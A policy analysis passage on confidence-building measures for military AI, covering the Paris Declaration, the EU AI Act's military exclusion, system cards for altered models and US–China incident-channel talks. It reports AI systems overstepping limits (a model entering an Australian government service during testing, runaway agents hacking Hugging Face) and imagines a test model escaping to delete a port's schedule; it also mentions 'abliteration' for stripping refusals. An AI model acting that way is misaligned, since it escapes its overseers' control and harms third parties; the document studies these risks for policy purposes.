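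Joint red-teaming would let people from several countries look for a model's dangerous abilities together. It needs little background in machine learning, so diplomats and officers could take part. Shoker and colleagues cite NATO's Locked Shields cyber exercise, which drew more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries in 2022. They also suggest table-top exercises, which would show a state how a rival's officials expect to respond when a model fails. They admit that states with little trust in one another struggle to organise even a simulation.

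Developers could also share evaluations and sets of requests that a model should refuse, such as those for help with chemical weapons. Small companies that cannot afford many outside experts would benefit most. American arms-export rules restrict some of the relevant information, so many companies test their models only on material the rules do not cover. Refusals also protect only against dangers that someone has already thought of. A military unit that defends against chemical attack may need some of the answers that a public model should withhold, so a shared set of refusals could be unsuitable for the unit's version of the model.

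The participants had no good explanation of why rivals would join. They suggested that states that accept monitoring could get access to testing facilities and pools of data, but conceded that this might not persuade the United States and China, which already have plenty of data.

### Adding the measures to the Political Declaration

Shoker and colleagues suggested that governments fold these measures into existing commitments, such as the Political Declaration on military AI. The timing was good, since they made the suggestion between the US draft of February 2023 and the relaunch that November. But the relaunched text does not include a hotline, incident reports or system cards, and its promise to release "appropriate information" is much vaguer than any of them.

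Endorsing states could still add measures addressed to AI developers, since they promised to refine the Declaration's measures and develop new ones. Their ministries could require a system card as a condition of purchase, which would make the Declaration's audit measure easier to carry out, and could report serious faults to the developer. Because China has not endorsed the Declaration, these steps would still have limited effect between the main rivals.

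### The Paris Declaration

In November 2026 several governments and companies signed a text that resembles parts of the 2023 list. President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. The Élysée published the text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and Government.nl published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

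The lists of signatories also differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, and notes that others may still join. The Dutch version, dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It omits Sakana AI without explanation, leaving nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

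The United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists China, Google and Meta as absent. Of the eight companies that the Pentagon announced in May for its classified networks, only OpenAI and Microsoft signed.

Google and Meta accept some voluntary pledges. In September they joined Anthropic, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Google also signed ten principles drafted by a British foundation, as LaCasse reported in early December in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. But no Chinese developer is on the White House list or the Paris one. The United States and China both endorsed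 a declaration on trustworthy AI in New Delhi in February 2026, along with 84 other countries, but it contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

#### Evaluation and disclosure

The Paris signatories agreed to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and tools. The framework is meant to focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on models that escape human control. The 2023 workshop had left out cyber risks because states were already discussing them elsewhere.

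The signatories will publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository, which could hold red-teaming protocols, risk assessments and stress-test results. A rival that did not sign could read all of this material and rerun a published test on any model it could obtain. But the signatories decide what counts as sensitive, and they are most likely to withhold the results that would matter most to a rival, such as how well a model plans a cyberattack.

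The developers also committed to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, which is roughly what a system card contains. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and maintain a means of shutting down model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. Unlike promises by armed forces, these commitments apply early in a model's life, before any ministry has adopted it.

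The words "within their control" limit how far the Paris promise reaches military models. A company cannot shut down a copy of an open-weight model that a ministry runs on its own machines. On American classified networks, the June 2026 memorandum's rule against suppliers disabling military systems adds a legal obstacle. OpenAI could therefore keep its promise for its public models yet be unable to stop the Pentagon's version.

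#### Early warning

Signatories also committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning. Companies could warn each other or a government, and governments could warn each other, about serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" and early signs of serious harm. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, including employees.

The Paris text is weak on detail. Its signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, but they set no deadline for a warning and no threshold for what is serious. The 1972 naval agreement at least specified how much notice each side owed the other. An engineer who finds a fault in a model could not tell from the Paris text whether to report it or to whom.

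A fault that makes the ministry's model omit the word "no" might well not qualify, because it is not a cyberattack and the model has not escaped anyone's control. The company could disclose the fault as a known limitation, but the ministry would have to notice the disclosure and work out what it meant for intelligence reports.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. These objections are stronger against regulation than against a CBM, since CBMs usually have no penalties. The declaration's bigger weakness as a CBM is that little of it is specific enough for an outsider to notice a breach. The French and Dutch versions list verification among the urgent needs, but none of the commitments that follow provides a procedure for it.

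| Measure proposed in 2023 | Nearest development by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | The United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents |
| Incident sharing | The Paris signatories committed to early warning, without a new mechanism |
| System cards | The Paris developers committed to disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks |
| Provenance and watermarks | The Paris text does not cover them |
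| Joint red-teaming | The Paris repository may include shared protocols |
| Table-top exercises | REAIM's Pathways to Action recommends them to states |
| Sharing datasets and evaluations | The Paris signatories plan a public repository of evaluation material |

#### Civilian evaluation institutes

Public institutes that test frontier models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, may do much of the work on common methods. The Paris text names the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science as one body that could make methods and results easier to compare and more accessible to countries in different regions. These institutes are useful for confidence-building because they have fewer commercial reasons than a developer to make a model look good. A government that receives a company's system card could ask its own institute to check it.

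A foreign institute's assessment may not reassure a rival. For example, the American institute that assessed Zhipu's model for cyber operations also told American officials what the Chinese military could download. A British or American finding about an American model could be just as useful to Beijing.

Civilian institutes normally test the developer's version of a model. If a defence ministry's contractor has fine-tuned the model and connected it to classified files, an institute would need the ministry's permission to examine the result and would probably have to keep its findings secret. The published evaluation would still be about the civilian model.

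#### The text's silence on military use

The Paris text does not mention military use. A developer that discloses a known risk in a model could argue that it has kept its promise whether the customer is civilian or military. On that reading, the text covers models that armed forces later adopt. The commitments to safety "across the model lifecycle" also support this reading.

The developer has promised nothing specific about a ministry's version of its model, and the signatory governments have not said whether their defence ministries will report incidents. An official could easily assume that the text covers only civilian AI, as most such texts do. One added sentence could remove the doubt by applying the disclosure and early-warning commitments to models supplied to armed forces, with an exception for operational details, though some signatories might not have agreed to it.

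### The EU AI Act's military exclusion

Civilian law treats military use more explicitly. The European Union's AI Act distinguishes between a model, such as a large language model, and an AI system, which is a product built around a model. In the running example, the company supplies the model, and the contractor turns it into a system for summarising reports. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as someone sells, deploys or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to both public bodies and private companies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended other parts of the Act in July 2026 but left the exclusion unchanged.

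The contractor's system is therefore outside the Act if it serves only the ministry, but the model may not be. In the current text, as given in Holistic AI's *Article 2*, the military exclusion mentions only "AI systems", while the exclusion for scientific research mentions "AI systems or AI models", so the omission of models from the military exclusion appears deliberate. The Act also applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

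The word "exclusively" also suggests that the exclusion does not cover a model sold to banks, schools and a defence ministry, since that model has many civilian purposes. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes is covered by the Act, and its provider must comply. Armed forces may still use such a system, and the Act does not apply to their use. Nor does it apply when a ministry uses a civilian system for defence, whether or not the ministry modifies it.

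| Case | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| The company sells its general-purpose model across the EU | Yes, to the company as the model's provider |
| The ministry's analysts use the company's ordinary chatbot for intelligence work | Not to that use, but still to the company's civilian product |
| A contractor builds a summarising system only for the ministry | Not to the system, but probably still to the company's duties on the model |
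| The contractor sells the same system to the ministry and the police | Yes, to the contractor as the system's provider |
| The company trains a model for one army and never places it on the EU market | Apparently not |

The company's duties on its general-purpose model therefore probably continue when an army becomes a customer. Modulos, which sells compliance services, takes the same view in *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, but it has an interest in a broad reading of the law. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the exempt systems as those "exclusively designed" for military, defence or national security purposes, which would leave a general-purpose model clearly within the law's scope. But the article in the law also exempts systems merely used for those purposes.

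Article 2, however, also protects the member states' powers over national security, whatever type of organisation they entrust with that work. A company that supplied a secret military version could argue that a particular duty, such as giving a regulator details of that version, interfered with those powers. It would have a much weaker case for withholding the documents on its public model. The boundary is also hard to apply, as an article in Verfassungsblog points out, because national security and public security overlap. The same summarising tool could be exempt when soldiers use it but covered when border police do.

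#### What the documentation would give a ministry

The Act's annexes, which EU-OSHA (2024) lists, specify two sets of documents for providers of general-purpose models. One is technical documentation on the model, and the other is information for companies that build the model into their own systems, as the ministry's contractor does. The company has to prepare these documents for its civilian customers anyway, so they could meet part of the need created by the Political Declaration's audit measure.

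The contractor's legal right to these documents is less certain. The duty is to inform those who build AI systems, but the contractor's system is outside the Act if it serves only the ministry. In practice, the company has little reason to refuse a paying customer documents that it gives to others, and the ministry can require them in the contract. A clause that asks for existing documents should be easier to negotiate than one that asks for new ones.

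The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions, so it affects training mainly through what the company must be able to document at release. A rival government outside the EU would learn something from the summary of training content that providers must publish, but the more detailed documentation is for regulators and customers.

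### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, excludes defence more completely in its framework convention on AI, which places "matters relating to national defense" outside its scope (quoted in SecurityWeek). The European Commission (2025) explains that this exclusion follows from the organisation's statute, so it does not show that governments considered military AI and chose not to cover it.

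Under a separate national security clause, a state "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its security interests, so it could still choose to apply it to an intelligence agency's model. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a blanket exemption and notes that it applies to any kind of organisation carrying out the activity. Exempt activities must still be consistent with international human rights law. Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert quoted in SecurityWeek, thought the convention would be hard to enforce because its principles were so broad and full of caveats.

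The convention can cover a developer's civilian work through whatever rules each member state adopts, but it does not apply to the ministry's use of the model for defence. Unlike the AI Act, it has no separate duties for general-purpose models, so the case that any duty continues after the ministry adopts the model is weaker than under the Act.

### Company documents and the military version

The Paris commitments and the AI Act produce information about a model before a ministry adopts it. That information helps only if it is still true of the version the ministry runs. A contractor may change the released model only slightly, for example by connecting it to a set of files, but may also fine-tune it or remove the training that makes it refuse certain requests.

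A military customer may have good reasons to want fewer refusals. A bomb-disposal team, for example, has little use for a public model that declines to discuss explosives. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy demanded that companies relax their terms. Doing so does not by itself change the model, but the new terms would not serve their purpose if the model still refused such requests.

Users can remove refusals from open-weight models without anyone's permission. The Paris developers acknowledge the risk from "abliteration", a technique that finds and suppresses the pattern inside a model associated with refusing. They say it is important to address this risk while keeping the benefits of open-weight models, but do not commit to a particular remedy.

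Different parts of a system card would survive these changes to different degrees. The table gives a rough guide.

| What the card covers | Files and instructions added | Model fine-tuned | Refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | Still accurate | Accurate but incomplete | Accurate but incomplete |
| Abilities | Mostly accurate, though new tools may add some | Needs new tests, since some may improve and others decline | Probably similar, but the model will use more of them on request |
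| Refusals | May change with the instructions | Needs new tests | No longer accurate |
| Error rate on a task | Needs tests on the ministry's own reports | Needs new tests | Needs new tests |

The war games by Rivera and colleagues suggest how much versions of a model can differ. The version of GPT-4 without safety training behaved more aggressively than the released version, which would therefore have been a poor guide to it. Shoker and colleagues mention another case, in which someone fine-tuned an open model, GPT-J, on posts from 4chan. Hugging Face hosted the resulting model, with its own model card, before restricting access and eventually removing it, so having a card clearly did not mean the model was safe.

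A model card could be worse for a rival than no card if it describes a different version from the one the military uses. Suppose Beijing read that an American model refused to help plan cyberattacks, and took this as evidence about the Pentagon's copy. If the Pentagon had removed the refusals, Beijing would be falsely reassured. When it found out, it might conclude that the card was meant to deceive, even though the company had described its public model accurately. Companies could reduce this risk by stating on each card which version it covers and that customers may have versions with different safeguards.

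The card would still give the rival a rough idea of what the underlying model can do, which the rival could check if the weights are public. It would also spare the ministry some tests, though fewer if a contractor has altered the model heavily.

It is also unclear who should write the new documents. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a law firm's guide to the AI Act, considers it likely that anyone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model into a new one becomes the provider of the result. On that view, the original company would not be responsible for documenting the contractor's version. The contractor might not be responsible either, if it supplies the new model only inside a military system and never places it on the market. In that case, or if the adjustment is too light to create a new model, the version that proposes targets could be the only one without a card.

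A ministry could fill this gap with a short supplement to the company's card. It would record whether anyone had fine-tuned the model or removed its refusals, and which tests the ministry had repeated afterwards. The full supplement would probably be secret, because it would name the model and its task. But the ministry could publish the blank form and state that every general-purpose model it adopts must have a completed one. A rival would then know that the ministry does not rely on the company's card alone, and which kinds of changes it considers serious enough to record.

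## The United States–China talks on AI incidents and human control

Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris text or endorsed the Pathways to Action. In 2026 the two governments dealt with AI mainly in bilateral talks around three meetings between President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed to set up a line on which each can warn the other of a serious AI incident. According to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, the two leaders also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. The wording of the incident line does not limit it to armed forces, which is unusual among the measures that rivals have accepted.

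### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

The two countries made an earlier promise in November 2024, when President Joe Biden met Xi in Lima. They agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted by Lonergan. The promise applies to any machine that might make the decision, whoever built it, so it covers a company's model as fully as a military one.

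The 2024 commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The nuclear clause that the United States dropped from its Political Declaration in 2023 had also covered actions that inform such a decision. Under the 2024 wording, an officer could ask a commercial language model whether a set of radar reports looked like an attack, and a president could act on the answer, without either government violating the commitment.

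Perry World House (2026) observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but have not formally committed to renouncing one. The Lima statement, for example, was a sentence in a published account of a conversation and required neither side to do anything.

### The Washington summit

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 put AI on the two leaders' agenda. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) credited the visit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". Practical work on AI started four months later as part of a trade negotiation.

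On Sunday 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York. Lonergan reports that the Americans proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency". According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, he also told CNBC that he hoped to discuss protocols for the main dangers, and named runaway agents and non-state actors.

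Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. The same round of talks covered tariff cuts and councils on trade and investment. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* adds that He and Bessent held the AI dialogue as the lead officials for their sides.

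Trump and Xi then met in Washington. The White House published the results late on Friday 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| Subject | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
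| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Topic | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Another Chinese account of the leaders' meeting, which Lonergan quotes, added that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI and that "AI must be kept under human control". The phrase is general and could refer equally to a runaway civilian model or a weapon.

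CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which it describes separately from the AI channel. A single event could involve both channels if an AI system appeared to have carried out an attack.

### "Super intelligence" and "AI"

In the American name for the dialogue, "super intelligence" means AI in general. The Trump administration uses the term this way because the president dislikes the older one. Someone who read only the White House text might mistakenly think the channel was just for exceptionally advanced AI.

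*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, "super intelligence". Beijing's version of the September agreement kept "AI". After the Shenzhen meeting, Chinese state media used the American term only when reporting Trump's remarks.

The difference probably matters little for now, but it could matter when someone has to decide whether an event belongs on the channel. A ten-year-old program that mistakes a fishing boat for a warship is AI by almost any definition, but an American official who wanted to avoid an awkward call might decide that it was not SI. A shared list of covered systems would remove that excuse, but neither government appears to have published one.

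### Bessent's agenda for Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York what he expected from the next meeting. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that he said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to share what works best when testing advanced models before release, and how to keep human judgment "firmly in command". He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but warned his audience to have no illusions about the two countries' differences.

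Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner and asked both sides to make cooperation the main theme and manage their disagreements. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public summary of the planned dialogue listed neither testing nor human authority. Those two items may have been American hopes more than agreed agenda items.

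The exchange on testing before release would do more for general-purpose models than anything else on Bessent's list, because it concerns the company's work before any ministry has adopted the model. The idea also has support in China's business press, where Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (24 November 2026) that the next subject worth discussing was what developers must do before they release a system.

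Abiri was writing about duties, but Bessent had offered an exchange of good practice, and Trump may not want to go further. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November he rejected global regulation of AI while Xi was calling for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Sharing test methods would not require Trump to change his mind, because each country could still regulate its own companies as it liked.

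### What the two sides said after Shenzhen

The leaders met on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC about an agreement on military AI, which he counted among the trip's major achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), another Reuters story, quotes him describing it in three different ways:

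- people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first version is very broad and would cover a model that chose which intelligence reports an analyst saw first, if that counted as a decision. The second covers only major actions, so a drone that picked its own target in a skirmish might fall outside it. The third is narrower still because it concerns only the launch of an operation, so a general could order an offensive in person and let software select every target after that.

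Bessent was speaking in a television interview and may not have meant to draw any of these distinctions. But there seems to be no published text showing which version the leaders accepted.

The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This nearly repeats what the Chinese side had published in September. Xinhua reports no agreement on military decisions. It says Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for cooperation, along with farm products and energy.

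Bessent's account could still be true despite the omission. Governments often leave things out of their summaries, and the pledge would have been a small concession for Xi because Beijing told a UN conference in 2021 that weapon systems should stay under human control. But the omission leaves Bessent's word as the only public evidence for the pledge, and as the American finance minister he commands no forces. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

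Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in China that week. The three announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). It is unclear whether those agreements cover AI in nuclear command. If they do, they would bring Russia into a promise that has so far been bilateral.

It is also uncertain whether the November exchange took place. The two governments had not announced a separate date for it by 17 November, and a week later Caixin still described it as due that month. Neither government appears to have reported a session by early December. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen, so the two sides may regard their talks around the summit as the exchange. If so, they have said little about what they discussed.

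### Who staffs the channel and what triggers a warning

Very little is public about how the incident channel would operate. EconoTimes found no statement of who would staff it, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either government should do after a warning. Berkowitz pointed out in September that nobody knew which incidents would be serious enough to report. Neither side appears to have announced that the channel is working, and in November Bessent still spoke of the two countries as establishing it.

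The public does know that a treasury secretary and a vice premier in charge of trade negotiated it. They are not ideal for handling a security crisis because they do not run cyber forces and may not see the intelligence that would show what had happened. But they talk to each other often, and a trade negotiator with a tariff deadline to discuss has more reason to answer a call than the Chinese military, which refused one from the American defence secretary during the balloon episode of 2023.

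The same arrangement exposes the channel to trade disputes. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres. Days earlier, the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) had welcomed dialogue on AI but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation while restricting exports. Suspending talks run by the same officials would be an obvious way for Beijing to protest against the next round of controls.

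### The reach of each measure

The channel covers incidents with advanced models, regardless of who built them or what they were doing, while the pledge applies to military decisions made with any model. The two are easy to confuse because Bessent speaks for both.

| Question | Incident channel | Human-control pledge, as Bessent described it |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | The two governments, through economic officials so far; no company | The two governments, and through them their forces; no company |
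| What does it cover? | Serious incidents involving "SI" or "AI", without a published definition | Military decisions, or perhaps only major actions or operations |
| At which stage? | Potentially any, from training to use | Use |
| What does another state learn? | That something has gone wrong, if the other government knows and chooses to tell it | That the other government has made a promise |

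The channel could therefore apply to a model earlier than most of the provisions in the Political Declaration or the Pathways to Action. A model can cause harm while its developer is still training or testing it, before any ministry has adopted it or any military commitment covers it.

EconoTimes reports that, according to OpenAI, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The company found no evidence that anyone had accessed records tied to individual patients. The harm seems to have been small, and Australia is an American ally. The Chinese government would have viewed the same intrusion into one of its ministries much more seriously.

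The pledge would apply to the ministry in the running example even though the ministry bought its model, but it would hardly change what the ministry does. When officers start asking the model for targets, an officer still approves each strike, so a human is involved. The pledge does not require new tests for the new task, or enough time for the officer to disagree with the model. An officer who approved eighty targets an hour would arguably satisfy all three of Bessent's versions.

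### A cyber incident abroad

Suppose the company in the running example is American and its military customer is the Pentagon. The company is testing a new version of its model by having it look for weaknesses in a practice network. A setup mistake gives the model access to the internet. The model breaks into the computers of a Chinese container port and deletes the loading schedule, which stops the cranes for a day.

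The port's engineers notice the intrusion first but do not know what it is. They can see that it came from an American data centre and moved faster than a human team would. Chinese officials also know from Pentagon announcements that this company's models run on American classified networks, so they could reasonably suspect that the American military was rehearsing an attack on China's ports.

The company has the evidence to correct them, because its logs record the model's instructions and actions. Reading the logs may take days, particularly if nobody there knows anything has gone wrong. The Pentagon can check its own operations and find that it did not order the intrusion, but it cannot explain what happened. The Treasury, which negotiated the channel, may be the last to learn of the incident.

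The company could telephone the port or publish an account, but only the US government can send a warning on the channel, and it depends on what the company tells it. The published terms do not require a developer to report to its own government, let alone within hours. Bessent does hold developers responsible in general, and in September he blamed OpenAI's management, not the software, for an incident in which runaway agents hacked Hugging Face. His view of who is at fault does not create a duty to report.

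Washington might also hesitate to call, because an early call could contain mistakes and would admit that an American model had damaged a Chinese port. But Beijing need not wait for that call. The channel should work in both directions, and Beijing would need only the port's own records to ask whether the Americans know anything about an intrusion.

Beijing would then have to decide whether to believe the answer, since a government that had ordered a cyberattack could also blame a runaway test. Washington could make its account more convincing by giving details that the port could check against its own records, such as when the company cut the model off. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly suggests in EconoTimes that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, although distrust could get in the way.

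The human-control pledge does not apply to the intrusion, because nobody made a military decision. It might apply a day later, if Chinese commanders considered retaliating. A person would then be involved in the decision, but would be relying on the same mistaken belief about who had attacked the port.

Other versions of the incident change who knows and who can speak.

| What caused the intrusion | Who probably knows the cause first | Who could warn or explain | Does the pledge apply? |
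|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own test | The company | Washington, once the company has told it | No |
| A criminal using the company's online service | The company, if its monitoring catches the misuse | Washington, once the company has told it | No |
| A criminal running a copy of an open-weight model | Perhaps only the criminal | Either government, with little evidence | No |
| The Pentagon's copy, going beyond its instructions | The Pentagon | Washington, if it is willing to discuss a military system | Perhaps, if this counts as a major military action |

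The last case is the only one in which the pledge might matter. A government would also least want to use the channel in that case, because an honest warning would reveal that the Pentagon had the model working on Chinese networks.

Even in the first case, the Pentagon's copy of the model may share whatever fault let the test go wrong. Neither the channel nor the pledge requires the company to tell the Pentagon, though a contract could.

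### Early talks and vague promises

Lonergan judges the September arrangements as confidence-building measures, by whether they help the rivals understand each other and make accidental escalation less likely. She finds some common ground, since both governments worry about AI in decisions on nuclear weapons. But Chinese leaders also regard AI as a risk to the regime and the Party, which could make it harder to agree on what to report. For example, if a model spread damaging rumours about Party leaders, Chinese officials might consider it a security incident while US officials might consider it ordinary speech.

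The best argument for starting now is that officials should know whom to call before a crisis begins. In *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) urge Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking. Their article went online a few hours before the White House fact sheet, when the summit seemed to have ended without a formal agreement on AI. Their advice suits the agreement that followed, which is little more than an intention to talk.

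Christopher LaRoche, in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, also values crisis contacts like those between Washington and Moscow in the Cold War. He is more worried that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves notice and no common understanding of how to respond. One of them could therefore still mistake a technical failure for an attack, as in the port example, and a working phone line would only partly remove that danger.

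Perry World House thinks people overstate the risk that rapid changes in AI will keep any agreement from lasting. It argues that the speed at which armed forces absorb AI into training and doctrine matters more, and that this takes years. The Pentagon's target of fielding new models within 30 days of release may weaken the point a little, but an office can receive a model in a month and still take years to change how it plans a campaign.

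Perry World House also sees an advantage in the technology's commercial origins. Companies have already published some of their standards and testing practices, so governments can refer to them in an agreement more easily than to a classified programme. This favours Bessent's proposed exchange on pre-release testing.

Public testing practices do much less to support the human-control pledge, which can reassure a rival only if the rival believes it. Neither government can see inside the other's command posts, and each has plenty of evidence that the other is racing. When Bessent announced the pledge in an interview, he also said that keeping America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese planner who heard both remarks would have little reason to change plans. The pledge may still help officers on either side argue internally against removing people from decisions,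 and each government can cite it if the other appears to break it.

The channel requires less trust than a promise about how the other side will fight a future war. A government that receives a warning only has to decide whether one message about one event is plausible, and it can often compare the message with what its own engineers have found. Officials can also practise with minor incidents and learn how quickly the other side replies and how accurate its replies tend to be.

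Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Tariffs will probably take up most of their time, but they could still name the office in each capital that answers the line and arrange a test call, so that each government would know the same day whether the other had answered.
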